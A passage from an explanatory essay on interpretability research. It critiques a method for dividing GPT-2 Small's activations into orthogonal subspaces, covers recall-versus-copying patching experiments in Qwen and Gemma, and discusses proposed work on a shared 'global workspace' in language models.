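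The average of 0.71 also comes from the best of 24 settings, whose averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, and Huang and Hahn chose that setting using the same five tests. They chose the setting for the autoencoder groups the same way, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but both scores would probably be somewhat lower on new tests. Changing the text used to collect activations made a larger difference. With OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, the best score fell from 0.71 to 0.61. If the parts were fixed features of the model, we would hope the score depended less on the text.

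### What the parts contain

Huang and Hahn interpret a part by looking for inputs whose activations point in a similar direction within it. In layer 4, one part groups inputs by the previous token, another by position in the text and another by topic. The position part can group tokens that are within a few positions of one another. These interpretations stay largely the same across inputs, as expected if a part holds one variable with many possible values.

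The division is less clear elsewhere. Five of the 11 parts in layer 4 represent the most recent few tokens in slightly different ways, and together they take up 512 of the 768 dimensions, or two-thirds of the space. Another part represents whether a token has appeared before, but represents the current token when there is no repetition. Huang and Hahn suspect it may mix two subspaces. They found no clear interpretation for two parts in layer 4 and four of 13 in layer 9.

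Although one part in layer 8 was unexplained, it had the largest effect in the test of the repeated name's position. Nearly all activations in it point in the same direction and differ mainly in length. Looking at examples would not have identified its role in the circuit, and a part that is easy to describe may not matter to the circuit being studied.

### Stored knowledge against the text

Huang and Hahn also studied two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, whose circuits nobody has traced in the same detail. For these they used prompts that should make two mechanisms compete. In one, a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature is followed later by a question about which prize he won. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training.

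Two edited prompts each disable one mechanism. If a made-up name replaces both mentions of Planck, the model has no stored knowledge to recall but can still copy. If it replaces only the first mention, the model can still recall the real Planck's field but can't copy it, because the text no longer says anything about him. Huang and Hahn patched each part at all token positions from each kind of edited prompt, using prompts about 552 people for Qwen and 719 for Gemma.

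Without a patch, Qwen copied the answer from the text about 60% of the time. Patching one 256-dimensional part from the first kind of prompt raised this to 100%, and patching the same part from the second kind left the rate of recalled answers unchanged, so that part affects recall and not copying. Another part, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. Gemma also had parts that affected mainly one mechanism. With random rotations and principal components, parts that mattered for one mechanism tended to matter for the other too.

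This separation is good evidence that some dimensions matter for recall and others for copying, but it doesn't show what each part represents. The part that affects copying might represent the answer in the text, or only that the name is repeated, which could trigger copying. Huang and Hahn also note that a correct partition could contain a part that both mechanisms use. Without a known circuit, one can't tell whether such a part reflects the model or a mistake in the method. Huang and Hahn also chose the settings for these models by comparing results, so the examples may show a cleaner separation than is typical.

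### What would favour overlapping subspaces

Neighbour distance minimisation uses a rotation, so it always returns orthogonal parts whose dimensions add up to d, even if the layer's groups overlap. Orthogonality is an assumption of the method, so its results are not evidence that the groups are orthogonal.

Its parts are also too large to isolate some of the structures that other work has found. They start at 32 dimensions in GPT-2 Small and can only grow. A one-dimensional inhibition channel, like those Merullo and colleagues found, or a two-dimensional circle of weekdays would share its part with at least 30 other dimensions. Huang and Hahn expect variables with few values, such as sentiment, to occupy much smaller subspaces than their method can isolate.

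The Gini coefficient can't settle the question either. Suppose 12 random subspaces of 64 dimensions overlap in GPT-2 Small and an experimenter patches each one exactly. Patching the subspace that holds a variable has an effect of 1, and patching any other changes about 64/768, or 1/12, of that variable. If the output responds linearly, the coefficient would be 0.44, compared with 0.92 for 12 orthogonal subspaces. The raw values of 0.50 to 0.89 lie between the two, but the method requires its subspaces not to overlap, and real variables may also spread over several subspaces.

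A better control would run the same method and the same patches on artificial activations with a known structure, say 30 groups with random overlapping subspaces of 64 dimensions. Huang and Hahn's toy tests of the method used only networks with clear orthogonal structure. If the overlapping groups also gave a score near 0.7, the GPT-2 result would not be evidence for orthogonal blocks over overlapping subspaces.

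In a real model, one could use one set of prompts to learn a subspace for each variable separately, without requiring the subspaces to be orthogonal. In layer 8, for example, the variables could be the repeated name and its position. One could then patch one variable on new prompts and measure how much the other changes. If the subspaces overlap, an ordinary patch should change both variables.

An oblique patch should remove that side effect, because it splits the activation into one contribution from each subspace and replaces only one of them. In the game example with the tilted coin, it gives exactly the readings of a genuine rock-and-heads vector, whereas the ordinary patch's readings were far off. If oblique patches changed the intended variable as strongly as ordinary patches do and changed other variables much less, that would favour overlapping subspaces over orthogonal blocks in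 the model's own coordinates.

This split is unique only if the subspaces' dimensions add up to no more than the layer's. If they add up to more, the experimenter needs a decoder that first works out which groups are active, but such a total would also be strong evidence against orthogonal blocks. In GPT-2 Small, thirteen variables that each need their own 64 dimensions would be enough, provided their effects hold up on new prompts, because together they would need 832 dimensions and the layer has 768.

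### A space that many circuits share

A circuit can also write its results to a common area where many other circuits can use them. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have such an area in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which most processing stays automatic and local, while a small share becomes available to the whole brain. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), people can report the activity in this small share, control it and use it in deliberate reasoning.

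The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens to find the equivalent in a model. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures the average causal effect of an activation on later outputs across many contexts, and so identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words. The resulting representations form the J-space, which Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) places in a band of intermediate layers.

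Unlike the parts in GPT-2 Small, the J-space is defined by what the model can do with a representation, regardless of which variable or circuit the representation belongs to. If many circuits write to the J-space and read from it, those layers can't have one private block per circuit. They could still be divided into blocks, with one for the workspace and others for automatic processing. The contents of the workspace would then share its dimensions and interfere with one another.

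The theory holds that the brain's workspace has room for very little at once. A shared space in a model need not have such a tight limit, because the limit depends on how many dimensions the space has and how later layers read it. If a workspace had 500 dimensions and 50,000 possible concepts with random directions, the threshold formula would allow 500/(8 ln 50,000), or about six, to be active at once. With 4,096 dimensions, it would allow about 47. Researchers could test for such a limit by adding concepts to the workspace one at a time and measuring how well the model can still report and use each of them. If interference sets the limit, errors should build up across all the concepts as their number grows. If later concepts instead displaced earlier ones and left the rest intact, the limit would more likely come from a mechanism that selects what enters.
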